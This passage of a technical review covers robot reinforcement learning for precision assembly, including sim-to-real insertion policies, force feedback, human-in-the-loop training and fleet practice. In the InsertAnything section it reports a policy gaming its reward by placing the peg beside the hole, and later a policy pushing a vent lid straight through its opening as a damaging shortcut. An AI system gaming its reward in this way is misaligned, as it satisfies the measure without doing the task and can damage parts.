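The real parts were 3D-printed, with 0.5 to 1.0 mm of total clearance. The researchers placed the socket haphazardly in a second gripper, which held it during assembly. The robot had no force sensor. The separate policies succeeded in 86.5 per cent of 200 attempts on 20 assemblies, and the shared policy in 84.5 per cent of another 200. When the robot also had to locate and grasp the parts, the success rate was 86 to 90 per cent over 100 attempts on five assemblies. These rates match the simulated ones, so most of the remaining failures already existed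 in simulation.

### Force feedback and tighter holes

The policies in both projects did not receive contact force measurements, and a robot without them can press too hard while it searches. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gave the policy a maximum allowable force as an input and randomized the physics during training, so the operator can set a gentler or firmer limit without retraining. The policy also predicts whether it has succeeded, which lets the robot stop early and tune the limit by itself. The researchers used it to join snap-fit connectors, which need a firm push, and to assemble a planetary gear system by threading nuts, inserting parts and meshing gears.

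*InsertAnything* (2026), from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also uses force, measured in three directions at the fingertips. The policy receives the hole's position, the tool's motion and the smoothed force. During training, the simulator shifts the reported hole position, changes friction and stiffness, and sets the force reading to zero in 30 per cent of episodes so that the policy does not depend entirely on force.

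The researchers also had to change the reward. When it was based on marker points, a policy that could not enter a tight hole learned to place the peg beside the block containing the hole, at nearly the right height, and collected reward for the small vertical error. They replaced this with separate rewards for sideways alignment, rotation and depth. Each millimetre of sideways error reduces the depth reward by about 10 per cent, and the depth reward falls to zero if a non-round peg is turned more than 1 degree from its correct angle. On a simulated hexagonal hole, success rose from almost zero to 98.2 per cent.

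In real tests at a nominal clearance of 0.02 mm, the researchers used a separately trained policy for each of four shapes and ran 20 attempts per shape. With force feedback, the policies succeeded 20 times on the round peg, 20 on the hexagon, 17 on the triangle and 18 on the L-shape. Policies trained without force succeeded 15, 10, 14 and 6 times, respectively. The researchers had recorded each hole's position by guiding the arm to it by hand, and the peg was already in the gripper.

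They then deliberately misreported the position of the hexagonal hole by up to 3 mm. The policy with force feedback succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts and the policy without it in 31. Mean peak contact force was 2.65 newtons with force feedback and 3.08 without. With errors of 2 to 3 mm, the policy with force feedback succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts and the policy without it in 7.

The widest test used a single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, which the group chose because it had transferred best to other shapes in simulation. Without retraining, the policy succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts (95.0 per cent) at plugging in a USB connector, two-pin and three-pin plugs, a power connector and three connectors from electric-vehicle battery circuits, and at meshing a gear. On the vehicle connectors, it succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts. The group recorded the target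 by hand for each new object, so the policy had to handle new kinds of contact but did not have to locate the target.

In simulation, force input mattered more to a policy trained on round holes when the hole shape was new. Zeroing that input lowered its success rate from 97.1 to 95.8 per cent on round holes and from 75.3 to 40.6 per cent on L-shaped holes.

*InsertAnything* also compares its policies with conventional search. Across eight simulated tasks, the force policies averaged 91.9 per cent success and four rule-based controllers averaged 20 to 29 per cent. The comparison is weak because the rule-based controllers were not tuned for each clearance, although an integrator would tune them. The spiral search, for example, widened by 0.75 mm per turn, but a clearance of 0.1 mm on each side requires turns no more than 0.2 mm apart.

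### Picking up the part with a hand

A two-fingered gripper holds a part in one pose, which simplifies insertion. Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *Play2Perfect*, used a five-fingered hand on a KUKA arm, with 29 joints in total. To avoid relying on random exploration, they first trained a policy for seven days in simulation to pick up 1,000 simple objects and turn them to random poses. They then trained it further on each assembly task, mostly with rewards for reaching a few key poses taken from the part's design file. This further training took two to five hours, while training from scratch produced no successes in 24 hours.

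On the real robot, a camera tracked the part and the policy had to pick it up from the table. The policy inserted the main test part, a T-shaped peg, in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 mm of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. Lum and colleagues define clearance as the hole's width minus the peg's, so the tightest case leaves 0.25 mm on each side. The mean time of successful attempts rose from 6.8 to 11.1 seconds as the robot searched longer. Before the assembly training, the policy had succeeded in 6, 2 and 0 of 10 attempts at the same clearances.

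Across all 60 real attempts, including a beam assembly and a table leg that the robot had to insert and screw in, there were 18 failures:

- six attempts ran out of time;
- the hand dropped the part during insertion in five;
- it dropped the part while turning it in three;
- the camera system lost the part completely in four.

Smaller tracking errors may have contributed to other failures, but the researchers had no independent measurement of the part's position. They had already made the beam parts three times larger and the table leg three times longer than in the original benchmarks, mainly because the hand hid smaller parts from the camera.

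### Using the robot's own joints

The policy in *Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses no camera or force sensor and is not told where the hole is. It has to infer contact from the last 0.6 seconds of joint positions, joint speeds and its own actions. This is possible because a force on the tool makes the joints move slightly differently from how the controller's commands alone would move them. An extra output, used only during training, learns to predict which points on the peg are touching the fixture, with the simulator supplying the correct answers. This shapes the policy's memory and cuts the practice needed to learn peg insertion by more than half.

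Bronars and colleagues' policy inserted eight kinds of 3D-printed peg in 173 of 237 real attempts, or 73 per cent. Most pegs had a clearance of 1.1 to 1.5 mm per side, and one with 0.5 mm per side went in 66 per cent of the time. Every attempt started with the peg in the gripper and already touching the fixture near the hole. The researchers call this a last-mile skill, since another motion has to bring the peg there and the policy cannot recover if the peg slips out and lands far away.

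The blind policy searches more efficiently than a fixed pattern. In simulation, the peg travelled a median of 37 mm before it dropped in, compared with 95 mm for a spiral search that was given the peg's correct orientation. The blind policy also handled parts it had not trained on better than a camera-based policy did. When the researchers halved the clearance, the blind policy still succeeded in 93.8 per cent of simulated attempts, compared with 54.1 per cent for the camera-based policy.

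*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses joint motion to make camera and force signals transfer from simulation to a real robot. Joint angles mean much the same in simulation and on the real arm, but images and force readings do not. Before reinforcement learning, a network learns to use recent changes in the images and forces to predict how the joints have just moved. Lighting and surface texture contain little information about joint motion, so the network learns to ignore them. A filter whose weights add up to zero also cancels constant errors. For example, if a force sensor always reads 2 newtons too high, the difference between two readings is still correct.

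Wang and colleagues tested their method in 30 real attempts on each of four tasks, with the part already in the gripper. The robot succeeded in 112 of 120 attempts, or 93.3 per cent, 2.7 percentage points below simulation. The peg had about 0.1 mm of clearance per side. A policy that relied on a separate camera estimate of the parts' positions scored 96.4 per cent in simulation, where it received exact positions, and 77.5 per cent on the robot. When the researchers moved a camera by 2 cm, that policy's success at meshing gears fell from 90 to 10 per cent, while their method's fell by at most ten points. Without the joint-motion training, their method's success rate dropped by 4.7 points in simulation and 27.5 on the robot.

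The same method without images succeeded in only 5 to 9 per cent of simulated attempts. This seems to contradict the blind policy's results, but that policy starts in contact with the fixture, practises on holes 10 to 15 times looser and has training signals designed to teach it to search by touch.

### Which results can be compared

The table gives the conditions of the real tests. Clearance is per side or in total only where marked.

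| Study and test | Successes | Clearance | Target position | Part in gripper at start | Contact force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, IndustReal, insertion | 100 of 120 | 0.5–0.6 mm | guided by hand, then up to 2 mm error per axis | yes | no force sensor |
| Tang and colleagues, IndustReal, pick up and insert | 107 of 120 | 0.5–0.6 mm | camera | no | no force sensor |
| Tang and colleagues, AutoMate, separate policies | 173 of 200 | 0.5–1.0 mm total | known in advance | yes | no force sensor |
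| *InsertAnything*, four shapes | 75 of 80 | 0.02 mm | guided by hand | yes | not reported |
| *InsertAnything*, hexagon, misreported hole | 38 of 45 | 0.02 mm | guided by hand, then up to 3 mm error | yes | mean peak 2.65 N |
| *InsertAnything*, eight new tasks | 152 of 160 | varies by object | guided by hand | yes | not reported |
| Lum and colleagues, T-shaped peg | 10, 9 and 6 of 10 | 10, 2 and 0.5 mm total | camera | no | not reported |
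| Bronars and colleagues, eight pegs | 173 of 237 | 0.5–1.5 mm per side | none | yes, touching the fixture | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, four tasks | 112 of 120 | about 0.1 mm per side (peg) | wrist cameras, no separate estimate | yes | sensor used, forces not reported |

Success rates can mostly be compared only within a single study, where the parts, robot and starting positions stay the same. For example, force feedback raised the number of successes at 0.02 mm from 45 to 75 in 80 attempts. Ranking the studies by success rate would be misleading. *InsertAnything* reached 95 per cent with accurately recorded targets, whereas IndustReal added errors of up to 2 mm to its targets. When *InsertAnything* misreported the hole's position by 2 to 3 mm, its policy's success rate was 73 per cent, though in a much tighter hole. Wang and colleagues tested a camera-based policy that follows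 IndustReal's approach, but they used different parts and a different camera arrangement, so its 77.5 per cent success rate does not show how well IndustReal itself performs.

Small samples add uncertainty. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 31 and 83 per cent.

One benchmark, ManipulationNet, allows comparison between laboratories by sending teams the same pegs and boards, made under the supervision of NIST, with five shapes at four clearances from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm. The *InsertAnything* group completed all 20 tasks, the first perfect score under the benchmark's protocol. A person may report the task's status, but the robot must make every insertion by itself. The group trained one policy per shape, each at 0.1 mm clearance, and used a conventional program to pick up and carry the pegs.

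### What remains of the gap

For rigid parts in a known position, most of the gap between simulated and real performance has closed. Locating the parts is now often harder than inserting them. Hand-recorded targets avoid that problem and are fairly realistic for factories, where programmers already teach positions by hand and fixtures keep the parts in place. In that setting, a learned policy can replace the tuned search routine. If parts arrive loose, the robot needs a camera, which reintroduces errors in locating them.

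Jamming persists too. Nearly all of IndustReal's incomplete insertions came from wedging, in which a slightly tilted peg touches the hole on opposite sides and friction locks it. Suppose the contacts lie a depth $\ell$ apart along a peg of diameter $D$. Friction can hold the peg in place if

$$\frac{\ell}{D} \le \mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. For a 16 mm peg and a coefficient of 0.3, this can happen in roughly the first 5 mm. Pushing harder only increases the friction, so the policy has to straighten the peg early or pull it back. Tang and colleagues suggest touch sensing and more accurate friction in the simulator.

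The chance of failure also grows with each added step. In the beam assembly by Lum and colleagues, the first step succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts and the second in 12 of the remaining 16, so only 12 of 20 assemblies were finished. If each of ten independent steps succeeded 95 per cent of the time, all ten would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Retrying helps if the robot notices the failure and can still reach the part. Lum and colleagues' policy sometimes picked up a dropped part and carried on, and FORGE's prediction of whether the task has succeeded could trigger a retry. *InsertAnything* lists checking the result and recovering from failure as future work.

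The simulations behind the results in the table all used rigid parts, and most held the socket rigidly in place. Lum and colleagues taped their real fixtures to a foam tabletop, where contact could shift them in a way that did not occur in training. Cables are much harder to handle, and Tang and colleagues warn that for tasks such as fitting an elastic cable over pulleys, the simulator may be neither accurate nor fast enough. The snap-fit connectors in FORGE are a partial exception, but a clip bends only slightly and mainly adds resistance near the end of the push, whereas a cable can take a different shape every time the robot moves it.

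## How much real-world practice a robot needs

Training on the physical arm avoids the reality gap but requires practice time. Published figures for that time range from 15 minutes to 800 hours, partly because some methods are better than others and partly because researchers count different things.

### Four ways to count practice

Sample efficiency means how much a policy improves per unit of experience. The unit can be any of four quantities:

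- robot steps, the number of decisions the policy makes during training;
- robot hours, the time for which training occupies the robots, including resets and pauses;
- elapsed time, from the start of training to the end;
- human hours, the time people spend on demonstrations, supervision, corrections, resets and set-up.

If training takes $N$ steps at $f$ steps per second, spread over $k$ attempts with an overhead of $t_o$ seconds each, and $M$ robots share the work, then

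$$T_{\text{robot}} = \frac{N}{f} + k\,t_o, \qquad T_{\text{elapsed}} \approx \frac{T_{\text{robot}}}{M}.$$

Suppose a policy needs 30,000 steps of practice at ten steps a second, split into 400 attempts with a six-second reset after each. One robot would spend 50 minutes moving and 40 minutes resetting, or 90 minutes in total. Four robots would finish in about 23 minutes but would still use 90 minutes of robot time, plus 90 minutes of human time if each robot needs its own supervisor.

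Improving one quantity can leave the others unchanged. A faster reset saves robot hours but doesn't reduce the number of steps. Running more training updates on each recorded step can reduce the number of steps needed, but it saves elapsed time only if the computer keeps up with the robot. Robot steps are the best unit for comparing algorithms, but a factory's costs depend on the other three.

### Why trial and error needs so many attempts

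A robot that makes 360 ten-second attempts an hour would need about 116 days without a break to reach a million.

A robot rewarded only for success learns very little from most of its early attempts. Suppose random movements bring a plug to its socket in one attempt out of 10, line it up in one of 50 such cases, and then push it in in one of 20. The robot would earn its first reward after 10,000 attempts on average, or about 28 hours at 10 seconds per attempt. If it started with a policy cloned from demonstrations, and that policy already succeeded 20 per cent of the time, it would earn about 72 rewards in the first hour.

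Random exploration is slow because random steps largely cancel out. If the tool moves 1 mm in a random direction at each of 100 steps, it typically ends up about 10 mm from where it started. The same 100 steps in one direction would move it 100 mm.

Learning from camera images increases the amount of practice needed. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and a network trained from scratch has to learn which of them indicate the position of the plug. Its only feedback is a single number at the end of each attempt.

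### From months of grasping to hours of practice

Google's researchers first handled the need for practice by collecting large amounts of data. One of their systems for picking loose objects out of a bin learned from 900,000 grasps. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained a successor on 580,000 grasps, which seven arms collected over four months in about 800 robot hours, or roughly five seconds per grasp. Pinto and Gupta (2016) needed 700 robot hours for 50,000 tries, so similar robot time can yield very different amounts of data.

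QT-Opt avoided the long wait for a first reward by starting with a crude scripted program, which succeeded in 15 to 30 per cent of its grasps. The learned policy took over data collection once its success rate reached 50 per cent. The arms scored their own grasps, and people mainly had to swap the objects every four hours during the working day, so the very high number of robot hours required little human supervision.

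The algorithm is a form of Q-learning and has no actor network. To choose a movement, it samples 64 candidates, keeps the six with the highest critic scores, samples 64 more around those six, and takes the best. Because the algorithm is off-policy, new experiments could reuse the grasps from earlier ones.

Training on the stored grasps alone gave a success rate of 87 per cent on new objects. After the current policy practised for another 28,000 grasps, the rate rose to 96 per cent over about 700 test grasps. The older system scored 78 per cent. The extra practice added less than 5 per cent to the data and cut the failure rate by more than two thirds. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that it let the policy quickly correct actions that the critic had rated too highly.

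The experiments also measured how hard it is to learn from images. Trained on the same 580,000 grasps, a policy that received only the camera image succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Adding whether the gripper was open to its input raised this to 58 per cent, and adding the gripper's height raised it to 70. Both facts are in principle visible in the image, but the network had not learned to extract them reliably.

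Later projects can also reuse recorded practice. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) trained new variants of QT-Opt on 559,642 stored episodes that robots had gathered over five months, without collecting more for training.

Other robots learned in hours when the task was narrower and the measurements were better. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained robot hands from scratch to flip a box in 4.1 hours, turn a valve in 7.4 and open a door in 15.6. Motors attached to the objects measured their angles and returned them to their starting positions, so the policy needed no camera and nobody had to reset the scene. The reward for the valve and the box rose steadily as the object turned. The robot earned most of the door reward only by opening the door, and that task took longer to learn, though it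 also involved moving an arm. Twenty demonstrations cut the training time to around two to three hours.

Zhu and colleagues measured practice time until a policy succeeded in ten out of ten test runs. A policy with a true success rate of 90 per cent would do that about a third of the time. A factory would need a more reliable policy, and gaining the last few percentage points of success rate can take a large share of the practice.

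### How HIL-SERL learns

HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop, sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning) cut the training time for camera-based assembly to about the same level. Luo, Xu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Jianlan Luo, the first author, also led the 2021 connector study. Each part of the system reduces one kind of waste.

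HIL-SERL processes its camera images with ResNet-10, a small network already trained to recognize objects in ordinary photographs, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret images from scratch. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations before training so that learning doesn't have to wait for a first success. A second network, trained on images of finished and unfinished attempts, determines whether each attempt earns the reward.

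The system stores experience in two buffers. One starts with the operator's recorded demonstrations, and the other fills with the robot's own attempts. Every training batch takes half its steps from each. If 20 demonstrations contain 1,600 steps and the robot has practised for 32,000, each demonstrated step is used 20 times as often as each practised one. Successful examples therefore stay common in training even when most of the robot's attempts fail.

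The critic, with weights $\phi$, minimizes its error in the Bellman equation:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q_\phi(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')\big]\Big)^2\right].$$

Here $Q_{\bar\phi}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Without it, every adjustment to the critic would also move the target it is trying to reach. The actor, with weights $\theta$, minimizes

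$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly. The second, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, is larger when the policy spreads its choices over more actions, which keeps the robot exploring. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\alpha$ during training.

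While the robot practises, a person watches and uses a six-axis mouse to take over when the arm gets stuck or is about to go wrong. The corrective steps go into both buffers, while the policy's own steps go only into the practice buffer. The person takes over often at first and less as the policy improves. The critic in HIL-SERL estimates how good the corrections are, and the actor can learn better ones, whereas an imitation method would train it to copy them.

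The operator needs some skill. Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections and warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, which makes the critic overestimate the value of earlier states and can destabilize training.

The policy makes ten decisions a second, and an impedance controller with a limit on contact force carries them out. The system expresses positions relative to where the tool started, as in the 2021 connector study. A separate critic decides whether the gripper opens, closes or stays as it is.

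### What HIL-SERL achieved

The team trained policies for 12 tasks, including fitting parts to a computer motherboard, assembling a shelf, mounting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and stretching a timing belt over pulleys. Each policy succeeded in 100 of 100 test attempts. The robots also assembled a complete shelf in 10 of 10 attempts by using three of these policies in sequence.

For comparison, the researchers trained an imitation method, HG-DAgger, on most of the tasks. HG-DAgger also lets a person take over, but it trains the network to copy the person's corrections. It received the same number of episodes and a comparable number of interventions. The table covers the six tasks closest to electronics and car assembly. Motion time is the number of robot steps divided by ten steps per second.

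| Task | Robot steps | Motion time | Training time | Success, imitation | Cycle time, imitation | Cycle time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 32,000 | 53 min | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 21,000 | 35 min | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 50,000 | 83 min | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 28,000 | 47 min | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
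| Mount a dashboard panel | 36,000 | 60 min | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 108,000 | 3 h | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The often-quoted training time of 1 to 2.5 hours applies to every task except the timing belt. In most cases, the policy or the operator was moving the robot for only about half of that time. Resets, deliberate stops and computation took up the rest.

Across all tasks, HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per cycle and imitation learning took 9.6. The discount factor, which favours quick success, explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning also lets the robot discover how to recover from its mistakes. When the dashboard panel jammed, the policy learned to lift both arms, break the contact and try again.

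On three of the tasks, the researchers removed the human demonstrations and corrections, and the policy never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48 per cent of memory insertions and none of the dashboard attempts, but it flipped an object in a pan every time. Corrections seem to matter most in tasks where a small contact error puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover.

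These results apply to fairly narrow conditions. The memory module was already in the gripper, and its starting position varied by 4 cm in two directions and 6 degrees of rotation. For the handover between two arms, the researchers did not vary the arms' starting position. They expect wider variation to require longer training. Training for each new task also starts from scratch, except for the pretrained vision network.

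### Starting from a pretrained model

A vision-language-action model can already approach and grasp many objects, so practice can focus on what it does badly. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has published two methods for such practice, one for whole tasks and one for the hardest parts of tasks.

Physical Intelligence's method for whole tasks is Recap, introduced in *π\*0.6* (2025). It trains the robot on demonstrations, an expert's corrections and the robot's unaided attempts. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. If the prediction falls from 200 steps to 150 after a movement, the program labels the movement as good. If it rises to 230, the program labels the movement as bad. This also helps trace a failure to the movement that caused it. If a robot grips the filter holder of an espresso machine at the wrong angle, it fails later,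 when it tries to insert the holder, and the value function can identify the grip as the mistake.

Recap then trains the model on all the movements together with their labels. When the robot is working, the program gives the model the "good" label, and the model generates a movement to match. The bad attempts still help, because the model learns from them how movements and scenes relate. In espresso making, practice more than doubled both the success rate and the number of drinks completed per hour, and the final model succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts. The robots also assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate packer.

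Retraining a model with billions of weights after every attempt is impractical. For short, precise movements, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) therefore leaves the large model frozen. An added network compresses the model's internal signals into a short list of numbers, the RL token, and is trained so that a decoder can reconstruct the signals from it. A small actor and critic learn from this token and can update hundreds of times a second on the robot. The actor also receives the large model's proposed movement and learns to edit it. A penalty keeps the edited movement close to the proposal unless the critic rates a different one higher.

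Physical Intelligence tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and inserting an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The robot learned the Ethernet insertion from 15 minutes of data, but the training session took two hours because of resets and other overhead. After training, the median insertion took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for a person controlling the arm remotely and 228 for the original model. Half the learned insertions were faster than the fastest human demonstration.

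### Getting more out of each correction

Other laboratories have since tried HIL-SERL, with more mixed results. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran it on five tasks with a different arm in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), and its success rate averaged 58.0 per cent. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, it reached only 10 per cent after 143 minutes.

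The researchers traced part of the trouble to how the critic assigns credit. Suppose the policy drags a part in the wrong direction, a person takes over, and the attempt ends in success. The Bellman equation passes the reward back through the entire attempt, including the bad movement, so the policy learns to repeat it. Their method first locates the bad stretch. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed, and a drop in its estimate before a takeover marks the start of the mistake. The program then lowers the critic's target $y_t$ for the steps in that stretch:

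$$y_t^{\text{corrected}} = y_t - \omega_t \max\big(Q(s_h,a^{\pi}) - Q(s_h,a^{\text{human}}),\; 0\big).$$

Here $s_h$ is the state at the takeover, $a^{\pi}$ is the policy's intended action and $a^{\text{human}}$ is the person's action. If the critic values the policy's action at 0.8 and the person's at 0.6, its values disagree with the person's choice by 0.2. The weight $\omega_t$ grows from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end, so the first bad step is penalised by 0.01 and the last by 0.2. An additional term pulls the actor towards the person's action and away from its own.

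The average success rate rose to 82.5 per cent, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The share of robot steps under human control (the intervention rate) fell from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent. Multiplying each task's intervention rate by its training time gives an upper estimate of human steering time, about 40 minutes per task with HIL-SERL and 24 with the new method. The person still had to watch the whole session. Success on the hardest task rose to 62.5 per cent, a large gain but still far from usable.

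Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich combined human corrections with a residual policy in *Res-HIL* (2026). They first trained an imitation policy on 20 demonstrations and froze it. The residual starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves like the imitation policy. When a person takes over, the program trains the residual directly to match the difference between the person's action and the frozen policy's action. It also subtracts a small amount from the rewards for the three actions just before the takeover.

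The tasks were two versions of a peg insertion, fitting a vent lid, and running a cable round an obstacle and into a socket. Each used two or three cameras. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks. The researchers repeated each training run three times and tested it from the same 50 starting configurations.

| Final success rate | Easy peg | Hard peg | Vent lid | Cable, 2 cameras | Cable, 3 cameras |
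|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

HIL-SERL failed completely on the cable, but 45 minutes of practice may have been too short, since it had needed six hours to learn a timing belt task. On the vent lid, it learned a shortcut, sometimes pushing the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. It was the fastest method on the three insertion tasks, at 2.0 to 2.7 seconds per success, because it was not tied to a slower imitation policy.

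Recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for the lid and 60 for the cable. At that rate, the 20 cable demonstrations for Res-HIL took about 12 minutes. Adding 45 minutes of supervised training brought the total to about 57 minutes of a person's time, nearly the same as the 60 minutes for the imitation policy with 100 demonstrations. Res-HIL scored 8 percentage points higher in both versions of the cable task. On the hard peg, Res-HIL reached 96 per cent with about 51 minutes of a person's time, while the imitation policy reached 60 per cent with 30 minutes of demonstrations. The team did not test whether another 20 minutes of demonstrations would have closed that gap.

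### Sharing practice among 96 robots

Adding robots makes training finish sooner but does not reduce the amount of experience a policy needs. The largest recent test comes from Tsinghua University, the computing firm Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the team's paper, describes two-armed robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. In one run, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour off for lunch. The run took 660 robot hours, or more than 27 days of nonstop work for one robot.

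The method starts from a vision-language-action model that has already learned from demonstrations and human corrections. After that, people supply no further movements and only judge whether each attempt succeeded, reset the scene and watch for danger. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the successful attempts for the ten most similar passages, comparing camera views and joint positions. The policy then trains more often on those passages, which show what other robots did successfully in similar situations.

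This method learns by trial and error without a critic, so it falls between reinforcement learning and imitation. In tests with 16 robots, it packed the phone in 86.7 per cent of attempts when it selected which passages to learn from, compared with 64.2 per cent when the program sampled past successes at random.

The starting policy succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 attempts. After practice on 96 robots, the rate reached 98.3 per cent. The researchers ran these tests on two robots that had contributed no training data. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the fleet size, so the 16-robot fleet had a sixth of the experience and gained 7.5 points, compared with 19 for the full fleet. Practice on eight robots made the policy worse than at the start, both at packing phones and at assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough successes to cover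 the ways it fails.

The same study reran both of Physical Intelligence's methods on its five tasks. They averaged about 85 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the starting policy and 97.3 per cent for the fleet method. The comparison puts both at a disadvantage, because the RL-token policy practised on a single robot and was then tested on different ones, and Recap received only one round of improvement.

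Running so many robots is also an engineering problem. During the phone run, 22 of the 96 robots had a total of 30 faults, mostly computer and network failures. Each robot worked independently, so the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of robot time to these faults. The researchers estimate that if every policy update had waited for one attempt from each robot, the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts.

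Human labour grows with the fleet even when nobody corrects the robots. If each reset and judgement takes half a minute of a person's time, 9,834 attempts in a day require 82 hours of work, though this work needs less skill than steering an arm through an insertion.

AgiBot argues that practice with the current policy improves a robot's performance much more than additional demonstrations do. It reports that in its own experiments, three hours of such practice improved performance by roughly 30 per cent, while 80 more hours of expert data added about 4 per cent. QT-Opt's last 28,000 grasps also support this. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AgiBot used fleet practice to train one general model for many tasks.

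### Is an hour or two practical for a factory?

The table shows what several of these figures include. It compares how much practice the policies needed but does not rank the methods, because the policies reached different success rates on different tasks.

| Study and task | Practice data | Robot hours | Elapsed time | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, grasping | 580,000 attempts | about 800 | four months | swapping objects during working hours |
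| Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL, memory module | 53 minutes of motion | 1.5 | 1.5 hours | 20 demonstrations, then constant supervision |
| Physical Intelligence, Ethernet cable | 15 minutes | 2 | 2 hours | data for the pretrained model, optional corrections |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues, cable routing | up to 45 minutes | 0.75 | 45 minutes | 20 demonstrations, then constant supervision |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | 9,834 attempts | 660 | one working day | demonstrations and corrections beforehand, then a judgement and a reset per attempt |

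An hour or two of training is short compared with commissioning a robot station, which may take engineers weeks. The memory module also needs demonstrations, which take about six minutes at the rate Iavorskaia and colleagues measured for pegs, and images for the success classifier, which take about five minutes to collect. Training takes 90 minutes, with a person watching throughout, and a test of 100 attempts adds perhaps 20. The total is about two hours of skilled work, not counting the time to mount cameras, set the controller's stiffness or repeat a run that goes badly.

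Two hours is negligible for a product that a line will assemble for three years. A firm that handles 40 kinds of connector would need 80 hours, or two working weeks, and would repeat some of that work whenever a supplier changed a part. The firm also loses production if it trains on the working station. A duplicate station avoids this, but the policy may not work on another robot. When the fleet researchers trained a policy with human corrections on a single robot, it sometimes did worse on the two test robots than before the corrections, possibly because it had adapted too closely to one machine and one operator.

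A robot's practice time is best compared with the hours an integrator would spend tuning a conventional search for the same connector. The 2021 connector study described that tuning effort but did not measure it, so the saving from learning remains uncertain. The case for learning is clearest where a conventional program is very hard to write, as it is for the timing belt.

An integrator needs predictable training times to quote a price. Iavorskaia and colleagues trained the same task three times on the same equipment and found little variation, with success rates at most 4 percentage points apart at each stage. Results vary much more between laboratories. HIL-SERL's success rate was 100 per cent on every task at Berkeley, averaged 58 per cent for Liu and colleagues, and in Munich ranged from 100 per cent on a peg to zero on a cable. The tasks, arms, time limits and operators all differed,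 so the effect of each cannot be separated. Still, the results show that a customer should not expect Berkeley's training times on an arbitrary part.

Unreliable training raises the average training time per product and makes the worst cases much longer. Suppose a two-hour run produces an acceptable policy 60 per cent of the time and engineers start again after each failure. The average is then 3.3 hours per product, but 16 per cent of products need at least three runs, or six hours. If the method could not learn a particular task, every run would fail, and the engineers could not tell early on whether the task was impossible or they had been unlucky.

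Current methods do least to reduce the need for constant supervision. The operator steers less as the intervention rate falls, but cannot leave while the robot might need help at any moment. NVIDIA is trying to automate much of this work with *ENPIRE*, in which software agents reset the scene, check the outcome and revise the training program while several robots practise. If one person could look after four robots instead of one, the 80 hours for 40 connectors would fall to little more than 20, even if the policies learned no faster.

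## Scoring attempts and resetting the scene

When a robot practises on real parts, a person or a machine has to judge whether each attempt succeeded and put the parts back for the next one. *Physical AI* lists operators and resets among the costs that limit real data collection. A simulator does both jobs automatically because it tracks every object.

### Rewarding progress or completion

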